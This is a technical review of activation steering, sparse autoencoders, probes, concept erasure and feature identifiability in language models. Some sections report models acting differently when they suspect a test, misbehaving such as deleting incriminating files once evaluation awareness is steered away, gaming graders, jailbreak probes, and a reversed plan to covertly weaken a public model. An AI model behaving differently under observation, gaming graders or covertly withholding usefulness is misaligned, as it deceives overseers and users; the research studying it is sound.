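Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then gave them lower priority. One reason was a test of whether separate features hold up better in unfamiliar situations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden by jailbreaks, then tested the probes on new datasets with new jailbreaks. They had expected a probe that reads only a few SAE latents to transfer well, because it is less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

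The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar data. No single latent could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction also fell short on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

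This is a harder test of transfer than Joshi and colleagues' change of word lists, and it gave the opposite result. But it tested detection, and a direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. The SAE also helped the dense probe, because the researchers had used the SAE's latents to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, and had removed them before the comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dense probe succeeded by mixing many concepts. If that is right, disentangling the probe would make it worse, because people group many different things under "harmful".

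In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team argued that researchers should judge methods by what they achieve on concrete tasks, and should try simple ones such as prompting, steering and probing before complicated ones. By this standard, a vector that changes the model's behaviour as predicted is stronger evidence than a latent whose description suggests that it represents a concept. The team admits that any test can mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

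The team still values SAEs for discovery. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But in earlier work on GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, Conmy and Nanda found a single latent for anger that steered better than an existing anger vector, though their results for weddings were mixed. Discovery matters for control because dense steering needs examples of the behaviour, and researchers can't collect examples of a problem they haven't noticed. Anthropic used SAE latents for this kind of exploration when it investigated the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

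### Steering in Anthropic's safety tests

Google DeepMind's main example of useful steering comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic checked this by steering against that recognition, known as evaluation awareness. It tried ten SAE latents and four dense vectors, with each vector computed from a single pair of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation.

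The main experiment used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made such remarks much rarer, and with some vectors the model misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones reduced the remarks less and led to no misbehaviour. The effect depended on the scenario, and in a test about financial crimes the model never misbehaved under any intervention.

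Google DeepMind reported that no method it tested, including SAEs, beat a vector made from one pair of prompts. The results were closer in Anthropic's longer simulated conversations, where at least two vectors, one of them an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, increased several kinds of bad behaviour. A vector made from two prompts can thus compete with a latent from a large trained dictionary, which is a good practical argument for dense steering.

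But this example also shows a weakness in judging interventions by behaviour alone. Anthropic wanted to learn how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test, and nobody knew the right answer in advance. Suppose the vector represented a mixture of evaluation awareness and ethical conduct, a possibility that Anthropic itself raises. Subtracting it would make the model behave worse, and researchers could mistake this for how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Lu and colleagues' jailbreaks don't have this problem, because anyone can see whether the harmful answers stop. Researchers can therefore judge a mixed vector by its effects when they know what the right behaviour looks like, but they also need to know what the vector contains when they use it to measure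 something unknown.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 tries to address this problem by comparing vectors. Anthropic steered Mythos 5 with three dense vectors for evaluation awareness and five control vectors built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If vectors with different impurities all had the same effect, the impurities would be an unlikely cause. But only one of the three, built from examples of an AI that behaves differently when observed, clearly reduced remarks about testing and increased misbehaviour. The controls also affected misbehaviour, by comparable or smaller amounts. Anthropic has evidence that another of the three makes the model friendlier and more conversational, and it expects some such mixing to be unavoidable.

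In the same model, Anthropic looked for grader awareness, the model's recognition that something will score its work. It couldn't measure this with SAEs, either because the dictionaries lacked the right latents or because its way of interpreting them was inadequate, but dense vectors worked. Steering against grader awareness in coding tasks reduced habits that seem designed to please a grader, such as announcing that the model was following the user's instructions. The solutions seemed to change little, but Anthropic did not measure other effects, so the only evidence that these vectors are selective is the researchers' impression.

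Anthropic also planned to use steering in a public model. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists steering vectors among several ways to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, and it now passes such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says early prototypes of the hidden safeguards had caused repeated reasoning failures, but does not say whether steering or another method was responsible.

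## The case for separating effects instead of features

A third position lies between these two. As in dense steering, the model's representation stays mixed, but researchers also try to control the side effects. They measure how each behaviour responds to a change in the activations, then choose an intervention that changes the target behaviour and leaves the others alone. If Buchan's vector lowers agreement with true statements, for example, they would correct it instead of decomposing it, by looking for a second vector that restores this agreement without bringing back the sycophancy.

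### The response matrix

Suppose that we score several behaviours and push the activation at one layer by a small vector v. To a first approximation, the score of behaviour i changes by gᵢ·v, where gᵢ lists how strongly that score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If the vectors gᵢ are the rows of a matrix G, all the changes together are Gv. We want behaviour 1 to change by 1 and the others by 0:

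Gv = (1, 0, …, 0)

This equation has a solution exactly when g₁ is not a combination of the other rows. If g₁ were 2g₂ − g₃, for instance, any v that left behaviours 2 and 3 alone would also leave behaviour 1 alone. Otherwise, let r be what remains of g₁ after we subtract its projection onto the space that the other rows span. This remainder is at right angles to every other row, and g₁·r = ‖r‖², so the vector r/‖r‖² has the required effects. No shorter vector does. Any solution v satisfies r·v = g₁·v = 1, so its length is at least 1/‖r‖, which is the length of r/‖r‖². When all the rows are independent, the same vector is

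v = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹e₁, with e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0)

The derivation never mentions features, so a vector can pass this test even if it mixes many concepts.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and two behaviours respond to changes in it according to g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Steering along (1, 0) changes the behaviours by 1 and 0.6. Subtracting from g₁ its projection onto g₂ leaves r = (0.64, −0.48), and dividing by ‖r‖² = 0.64 gives (1, −0.75). This corrected vector changes the behaviours by 1 and 0, but it is 25% longer. The extra length grows quickly as the two responses become more alike. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the corrected vector would be 2.3 times as long as the original, and at 0.99 it would be seven times as long. The extra length is a problem because strong steering makes text unusable.

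Suppose a third behaviour, which nobody listed, has g₃ = (0, 1). The original vector didn't move it, but the corrected one moves it by −0.75.

| Steering vector | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Corrected, (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Compromise, (1, −0.29) | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 |

No vector in two dimensions isolates behaviour 1 from both of the others, because only the zero vector is at right angles to both g₂ and g₃. The best option is a compromise such as the one in the table, which minimises the sum of the squared side effects. Superposition poses the same problem on a larger scale, since at most 4,096 behaviours can all be separable in an activation with 4,096 coordinates. But an operator who cares about fifty behaviours needs to separate only those fifty, which is well below that limit.

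Adding controls also helps separate effects. Suppose that a change elsewhere in the model affects only behaviour 3. The vectors gain a third coordinate, becoming g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and g₃ = (0, 1, 1), and the change (1, −0.75, 0.75) moves only behaviour 1. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) add controls inside attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens. A head's query determines which tokens it draws on, and its values determine what it takes from them. Steering the head's input changes the query and values together in a fixed way, so they steer each with its own vector and strength. This worked best in 13 of 16 experiments on two models.

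### Measuring the responses

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built something close to G. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors, ran the text back through the model, and recorded how much each of 16,384 SAE latents changed on average. They then fitted a linear map from steering vectors to these changes. Here they used the latents to measure the effects of steering, not to steer. The difference matters because what a latent detects can differ from what it causes. For example, a latent that fires on months following a day, as in "1st of January", made the model write the digits of years when they steered with it.

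The targeted vector for a chosen latent is the direction that raises it most per unit of length, minus a correction for changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the vector. Each method's score is the product of a model judge's ratings for topic and coherence, taken at the method's best steering strength. Across nine topics, such as weddings and London, the targeted vectors averaged 0.36, difference-in-means vectors 0.22 and the latents' own decoder directions 0.13. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the targeted vectors' lead was smaller. They averaged 0.34, compared with 0.25 for difference in means and 0.22 for decoder directions, and difference in means scored highest on four topics.

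They also tried the pseudoinverse, the exact method the derivation above recommends. It averaged only 0.12, and for London it scored 0.07 where their simpler vector scored 0.54. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the simpler vector already allows for side effects, because they had scaled every test vector to raise the model's prediction error by the same amount. A direction that disturbs many latents therefore got a smaller push and looked less effective. This explains why the simpler vector does well but not why the pseudoinverse does so badly. Measurement error is a likely reason, because an inverse depends heavily on small differences between similar rows, and errors in the measured rows can easily be larger than those differences.

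Even perfect measurements would not identify a unique steering vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many directions in activation space have no first-order effect on a model's output. Adding such a direction to a steering vector therefore makes no visible difference, which experiments on five traits and two model families confirmed. This partly helps anyone who wants to separate effects, because two vectors with different contents can control a model equally well. But directions with no first-order effect can't help separate behaviours. If most directions are like this, G has less room for separating behaviours than the size of the activation suggests.

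### Minimising collateral damage

Where exact separation is impossible or too fragile, one can minimise the total side effect, as the compromise vector does. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, make this their objective. Their method, COAST, rescales the activation h to unit length and looks for a steered activation x, also of unit length, that has a required reading c along the target direction d. Among all such x, it chooses the one that minimises

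(x − h)ᵀM(x − h), where M is the average of ffᵀ over all other feature directions f

The expression is the average squared change in the readings of the other features. Nobody can list those features, so M has to be approximated. Nguyen and colleagues considered using an SAE's dictionary, but that requires a good SAE for every layer, and their formula for it doesn't account for features often occurring together. They instead used the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This choice penalizes changes most along directions in which activations are usually large, and it doesn't require identifying any features.

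They tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests while answering questions from six standard benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than those steered by ordinary vector addition. But ordinary addition also changes the activation's length, so the more informative comparison is with Slerp, which rotates the activation towards d without changing its length and treats changes in all other directions as equally damaging. COAST's largest gains over Slerp were only 2.1 percentage points in compliance and 0.3 in average accuracy, and on Qwen2.5-14B it was slightly worse on both. Most of the improvement over ordinary steering therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed, and very little from knowing which directions are more damaging to change.

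In Qwen, collateral damage correlated with accuracy on every benchmark, always more strongly than −0.9, and the researchers take this as evidence that it predicts lost performance. However, the data points come from varying the steering strength. Stronger steering increases the damage score and lowers accuracy, so a cruder measure of the size of the change might have correlated almost as well. The objective also covers readings at the steered layer, not the behaviour that the rows of G describe.

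### Erasing a concept

Sometimes the aim is to stop a concept from influencing the model. *LEACE* (2023) gives a precise condition for this. No linear classifier can detect a concept better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, the method finds the one that changes the activations least. For a concept with two values, difference-in-means vector δ, overall mean μ and covariance matrix C, its formula reduces to

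h' = h − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ]

Directional ablation uses the same direction to measure how much to remove and to remove it. The edit above also subtracts a multiple of δ, but it measures the amount along C⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot for other reasons. It can therefore leave more of the other concepts intact without splitting δ into separate features.

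The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and for the data used to fit the edit. Later layers are nonlinear and might still recover the concept. There is also a conflict when the concept goes together with something worth keeping, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove. Suppose that we want to erase formality but keep French, and that 70% of the formal texts are French but only 20% of the informal ones. If formality made no difference to the average activation within either language, the formal and informal averages would still differ by

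(0.7 − 0.2) × (French average − English average)

Equalising them would also equalise the French and English averages, which would remove the linear signal for French. So erasure must either remove that signal or leave formality detectable among texts in the same language.

He's group tested this on images, including chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung often goes together with a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but it doesn't remove what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis. Users of such methods therefore have to judge, rather than measure, which associations count as side effects.

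### Steering only some inputs

An intervention can also be selective by acting only where it is needed. Activation capping does this, as does conditional activation steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). CAST uses one vector to recognise a kind of prompt and another to change behaviour. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, a prompt qualifies for steering when the cosine similarity between its activation and the first vector exceeds a threshold. CAST then adds the second vector at every token of the answer, without checking again.

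*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a matrix Δ and steers by h' = h + αΔh. It fits Δ to turn activations from harmful prompts into the refusal vector, while requiring ΔH = 0, where the columns of H are activations from harmless prompts. For example, if the third coordinate is always 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, Δ can multiply the refusal vector by half that coordinate. This gives harmful prompts the full vector and leaves harmless prompts' activations unchanged. Real activations rarely have a coordinate that is exactly zero, so *AlphaSteer* uses the directions in which harmless activations are smallest.

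They tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak, on harmless questions that sound dangerous and on school mathematics problems. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Method | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless questions answered | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 | 92 | 81 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 | 4 | 65 |
| CAST | 81 | 90 | 0 |
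| AlphaSteer | 92 | 91 | 84 |

AlphaSteer uses the same refusal vector that left the model answering only 4% of the harmless questions when it was applied to every prompt, so all of the added selectivity comes from the rule for applying it. The results on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were similar. These results are the best evidence for separating effects, because the improvement is large and the vector is as mixed as before. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

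CAST's result shows that the choice of tests matters. Testing only on the harmless questions would have revealed a two-point drop, but not that the model could no longer do any mathematics. Sheng's group thinks that CAST misclassified the mathematics problems as harmful requests. The comparison may be unfair to CAST, which its developers say is highly sensitive to its settings, but anyone using it in practice would also have to get those settings right.

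These methods need a way to recognise which inputs to steer. This is realistic for harmful requests, since Smith and colleagues' dense probe detected them almost perfectly without separate features. Recognising inputs helps less when the behaviour should change everywhere. Someone who wants shorter answers to all questions would have to steer on every question, and any side effect on politeness would remain.

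### Feedback control

A fixed steering vector gives the same push however far the activation is from where it should be. Feedback control adjusts the push, as a thermostat does. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, a different group from the developers of COAST, treat the layers of a model as steps in time. At layer k, the error e(k) is the average activation on examples with the wanted behaviour minus the average on the examples that need steering. The controller adds

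u(k) = Kₚe(k) + Kᵢ[e(1) + … + e(k)] + K_d[e(k) − e(k − 1)]

where the three constants set the weight of each term. They show that ordinary difference-in-means steering amounts to the first term alone, which can leave a permanent error. If steering removes half the error at each layer and the model's own computation adds 1 back, the error settles at 2. The sum of past errors keeps growing until the error is gone, and the last term limits overshooting. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error levelled off above zero with the first term alone and settled near zero with all three.

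Feedback control brings steering closer to its target but doesn't make it more selective. The error is still a difference in means between two sets of examples, so reducing it also reduces any accidental differences between the sets. To control side effects, the controller would also need feedback on measured changes in the other behaviours.

### Behaviours that nobody listed

Every method that separates measured effects protects only the behaviours that someone thought to measure. The example with three behaviours shows that correcting a known side effect can even create an unknown one.

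In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects on prompts similar to the targeted request. They collected 400 cases in which a model had given real help with a harmful request. For each case they wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five that reused the alarming words. They then applied AlphaSteer, CAST and two other steering methods to four models, using 50 cases for each. Methods that made a model refuse the harmful variants could also make it refuse many of the similar harmless prompts, even when its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Rules that work on a standard set of harmless questions may therefore fail on ones that more closely resemble an attack.

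A tester could have guessed that harmless prompts about weapons were at risk, but the side effects in *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) would be much harder to guess. The researchers trained models on documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Afterwards, the models rarely or never showed either behaviour. But after further training on the duck style alone, they began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour left out of the further training rose from 0% to between 23% and 93% of answers. Steering could also bring out this hidden behaviour without further training.

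In another experiment, some documents linked the duck style to discouraging friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. No document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, but training on the duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers to questions designed to test for it. Few testers would list whisky among the behaviours to protect when changing how a model explains science. Even if one did, a small test push might leave the rate at 0%, and the row for whisky in G would appear to be all zeros.

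Testers could choose better lists of behaviours to test if they could predict which ones an intervention would affect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that some side effects can be predicted, though the useful predictors differ between models and dictionaries. The other safeguard is to keep interventions small and rare, which reduces the damage to both listed and unlisted behaviours.

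### Responses that change with strength and context

G describes small pushes, but useful steering may need large ones. A vector that has no first-order effect on a behaviour can still have a second-order effect, which grows with the square of the strength. If that effect is 0.05 at strength 1, it is 0.8 at strength 4. Chalnev and colleagues saw something similar when they turned their London vector up well past its best strength. The text was still about London, but almost all of it covered fashion shows and art exhibitions. Measuring effects at the planned strength avoids part of this problem. But the combined effect of large pushes may differ from the sum of their separate effects, so each new combination of vectors needs its own test.

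Correcting the vector is harder when responses depend on context. Suppose that in some conversations behaviour 2 responds as before, with g₂ = (0.6, 0.8), while in others it responds with g₂ = (0.6, −0.8). The corrected vector (1, −0.75) still works in the first kind of conversation, but in the second it changes behaviour 2 by 1.2, twice as much as the uncorrected vector. Averaging the measurements doesn't help, because the average response is (0.6, 0), which is parallel to g₁, so no fixed vector can change one behaviour without changing the other on average. A vector that changes with the context could do so, using (1, −0.75) in the first kind of conversation and (1, 0.75) in the second. Context also matters in practice. Buchan's vector harmed agreement with true statements far more when the prompts had neutral wording.

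Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, recompute the direction for each context. They work at the last layer, where the activation directly determines the probability of each possible next token. After "He is my", steering towards female words should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. Simply adding the vector β from a linear probe for the concept can shift probability to "friend" as well. Their method, dual steering, takes small steps s that satisfy

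Cov(γ)s = εβ

where γ is the vector the model assigns to each token, Cov(γ) is the covariance of these vectors under the model's current predictions, and ε is a small number. The predictions depend on the text so far and change as steering proceeds, so the researchers solve the equation again at every step. In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image model, dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding β did. When they steered Gemma towards third-person verbs, for example, adding β gave a lot of probability to "to", while dual steering moved it from words such as "maintain" to "maintains".

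Park and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, dual steering reaches a given level of the target concept with the least possible change to everything else. One condition, which they call stringent, is that the probe measures the target concept and nothing entangled with it. When this condition failed, dual steering still did better than adding β, but the proof no longer applied. Any attempt to separate effects faces the same difficulty, because it first requires measuring each effect separately. If a probe for French also picked up formality, some added formality would count as success even with a perfect solution for v.

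## Can a model's true features be identified?

Steering with a model's true features requires finding them first. The features are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of directions, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that pictures of an object vary in two independent factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define two new factors:

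u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. The formulas turn a round cloud of points by 45 degrees, which doesn't change how it looks. Any program that draws pictures from z can also draw them from u by first rotating u back. Both descriptions produce the same pictures equally often, so even unlimited data wouldn't let us tell them apart. But they differ as controls, because raising u₁ by √2 while keeping u₂ fixed makes the object both one unit larger and one unit brighter.

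The rotation can't be detected because the cloud is round. If the factors had uniform distributions, the cloud would be a square, and its corners would reveal the original axes. Linear independent component analysis uses such clues to recover factors from linear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem generally has no unique solution. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations preserve the factors' distribution exactly while making every new factor depend on every old one. One such transformation stretches each factor until its distribution is normal, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching. *A Commentary on the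 Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not help.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six disentanglement methods. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

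These results rule out a method that works on all data, but a method can still succeed by using some known structure. For example, Joshi and colleagues' Sparse Shift Autoencoder uses pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts. Ordinary SAEs are trained without such pairs and rely on the assumptions that activations are sums of concept directions and that only a few concepts are present at a time.

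### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Even when the dictionary D of feature directions is known, superposition allows infinitely many combinations of them to add up to the same activation, because there are more directions than dimensions. Requiring the code f, the list of coefficients on the directions, to be sparse excludes most of these combinations. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the spark condition from earlier mathematical work. It requires that if two codes f and f' each have at most k nonzero entries and Df = Df', then f = f'. This holds exactly when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent.

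Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one latent may be active, each activation has at most one code. If two may be active, the activation (1, 1) could be the third direction alone or the sum of the first two. If the first direction represents French and the second represents formality, the activation does not show whether the model represents formal French as one concept or as two.

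If two dictionaries both satisfy the condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, using at most k latents per example, then they must be the same up to order and scale. The set in the theorem contains k·C(m, k)² examples, where m is the number of latents and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ examples, far more than any dataset could hold.

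That many examples are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Song and colleagues ran a small simulation with 16 true directions in eight dimensions and three active at a time. The theorem's set would have 940,800 examples, but a TopK SAE recovered the directions from 50,000, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. An SAE trained with a sparsity penalty reached only 0.63.

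The simulation gave the SAE the right number of latents and the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. In a larger simulation with 80 true directions, SAEs with 160 latents still matched the true directions at 0.95, but matched one another only at 0.77, because different runs filled the spare latents differently. Two SAEs can therefore differ even when both contain nearly all the true directions. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, SAEs matched the true directions at 0.75 and one another at 0.60.

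### Recovery guarantees for SAEs

These uniqueness results compare dictionaries that already fit perfectly, so they don't show that training an SAE leads to the right one. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the best solution for a simplified SAE. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the features' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the SAE misses the third feature and ranks the first above the second.

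In their model, each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others. They prove full recovery only in the limit as S approaches 1, where two features are almost never present together. This condition fits ordinary text poorly, since a passage can be in French, formal and about medicine all at once.

The effect on steering depends on which part of the SAE is wrong. The SAE in the example has learned all three directions correctly and gets only their strengths wrong, so adding a decoder direction would work as intended. Clamping would not, because setting the second latent to 1.0 would add 0.8 to a feature that is already at 1.0. When features are less sparse, however, Cui and colleagues prove only that the correct directions are one of the best solutions, so other dictionaries might do equally well.

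Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a more positive result by changing how SAEs are trained. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few concept directions with non-negative strengths. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent fires on some inputs but not too many. They prove that it recovers all the true directions if the data fit this assumption and meet further conditions. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, an improved variant learned more consistent latents than TopK SAEs did. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the true directions in those models, so the tests can't show whether the variant recovered them.

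In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability as agreement between training runs, which researchers can measure. They call agreement a bare minimum, since two runs that find different features can't both be right. But agreement doesn't show that the features are the true ones, because all the runs could make the same mistake.

They first prove that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. As the example of formal French shows, two SAEs with identical directions can still use different latents for the same activation. They then give conditions under which both the directions and the latent values nearly agree. The reconstruction error must be small for practically every activation. No two latents may always occur together, and their strengths must vary enough. Finally, if S is the set of latents active on either of two random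 inputs, every code z that uses only latents in S must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. This keeps the directions in S close to right angles. For two unit directions with cosine similarity c, for instance, setting both latents to 1 gives ‖z‖² = 2 and ‖Dz‖² = 2 + 2c, so δ must be at least as large as c.

They made three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. They allowed latents to take negative values, penalised pairs of directions that were far from perpendicular, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over several steps. The table shows agreement between runs, measured by the average cosine similarity of matched directions and the overlap between the sets of active latents. The simulated data have 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

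| SAE | Simulated, directions | Simulated, active latents | Pythia-160M, directions | Pythia-160M, active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method solves the simulated problem almost perfectly, but on a real language model its runs agree with each other slightly less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. It had the lowest reconstruction error on the real model, so poor reconstruction can't easily explain the difference. Nelson and colleagues think training fails to find the best solution. Alternatively, real activations may not be sparse sums of a fixed list of directions, in which case none of these guarantees would apply.

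### Agreement between training runs

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If training always found the same features, changing the seed would change only their order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one so as to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

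Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so a latent that is easy to describe won't necessarily appear in another run. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents, and rose with longer training.

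Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same model. But this is an average cosine similarity, not a share of latents, so a third of the pairs could have a similarity of only 0.4 if the rest matched perfectly. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group of latents and 0.51 for the rarest. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would have to rely on the less reproducible latents.

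In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each and 64 active at a time. About 52% of the latents were what they call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents often responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. With more training, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

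Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in every run. A simulation suggests why. It had 80 true directions spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. The SAEs found the first 80 almost every time, but a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. As with the round cloud of size and brightness, the data seem to determine the plane but not its axes. If this also happens in real models, an operator could rely on the plane as a whole, but not on any single latent in it.

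Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The SAEs' latents could still get high scores for the accuracy of their descriptions, but few were stable. Checking stability can therefore reveal meaningless latents that description scores alone would not.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. On Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable across three seeds when 64 latents were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were. For SAEs with 64 active latents, six simple statistics ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to those of its neighbours. Latents in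 crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. An operator could use such a prediction to avoid steering with a latent that probably exists in only one training run.

### Steering vectors and the null space

Dense steering has an identifiability problem of its own. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath ask whether a model's outputs can determine which vector lies behind a behaviour. Let the matrix J describe how small changes in an activation affect the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. Steering with strength α changes the logits by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then

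J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. All the directions with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a real model has a null space. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, J has 4,096 columns and many more rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, so it could have full rank and no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the activation space is null, but they calculate this from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from J. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the second is always 0 in the sample, and the output is h₁ + 5h₂. The activations vary only along the first coordinate, but a push along the second changes the output five times as much as an equal push along the first. Steering can easily push activations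 in directions in which they rarely vary without steering.

The small sample is another problem. If the researchers used one activation per prompt, as their definitions suggest, they could not have found variation in more than 199 directions, whatever the model. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two kinds of null space are the same.

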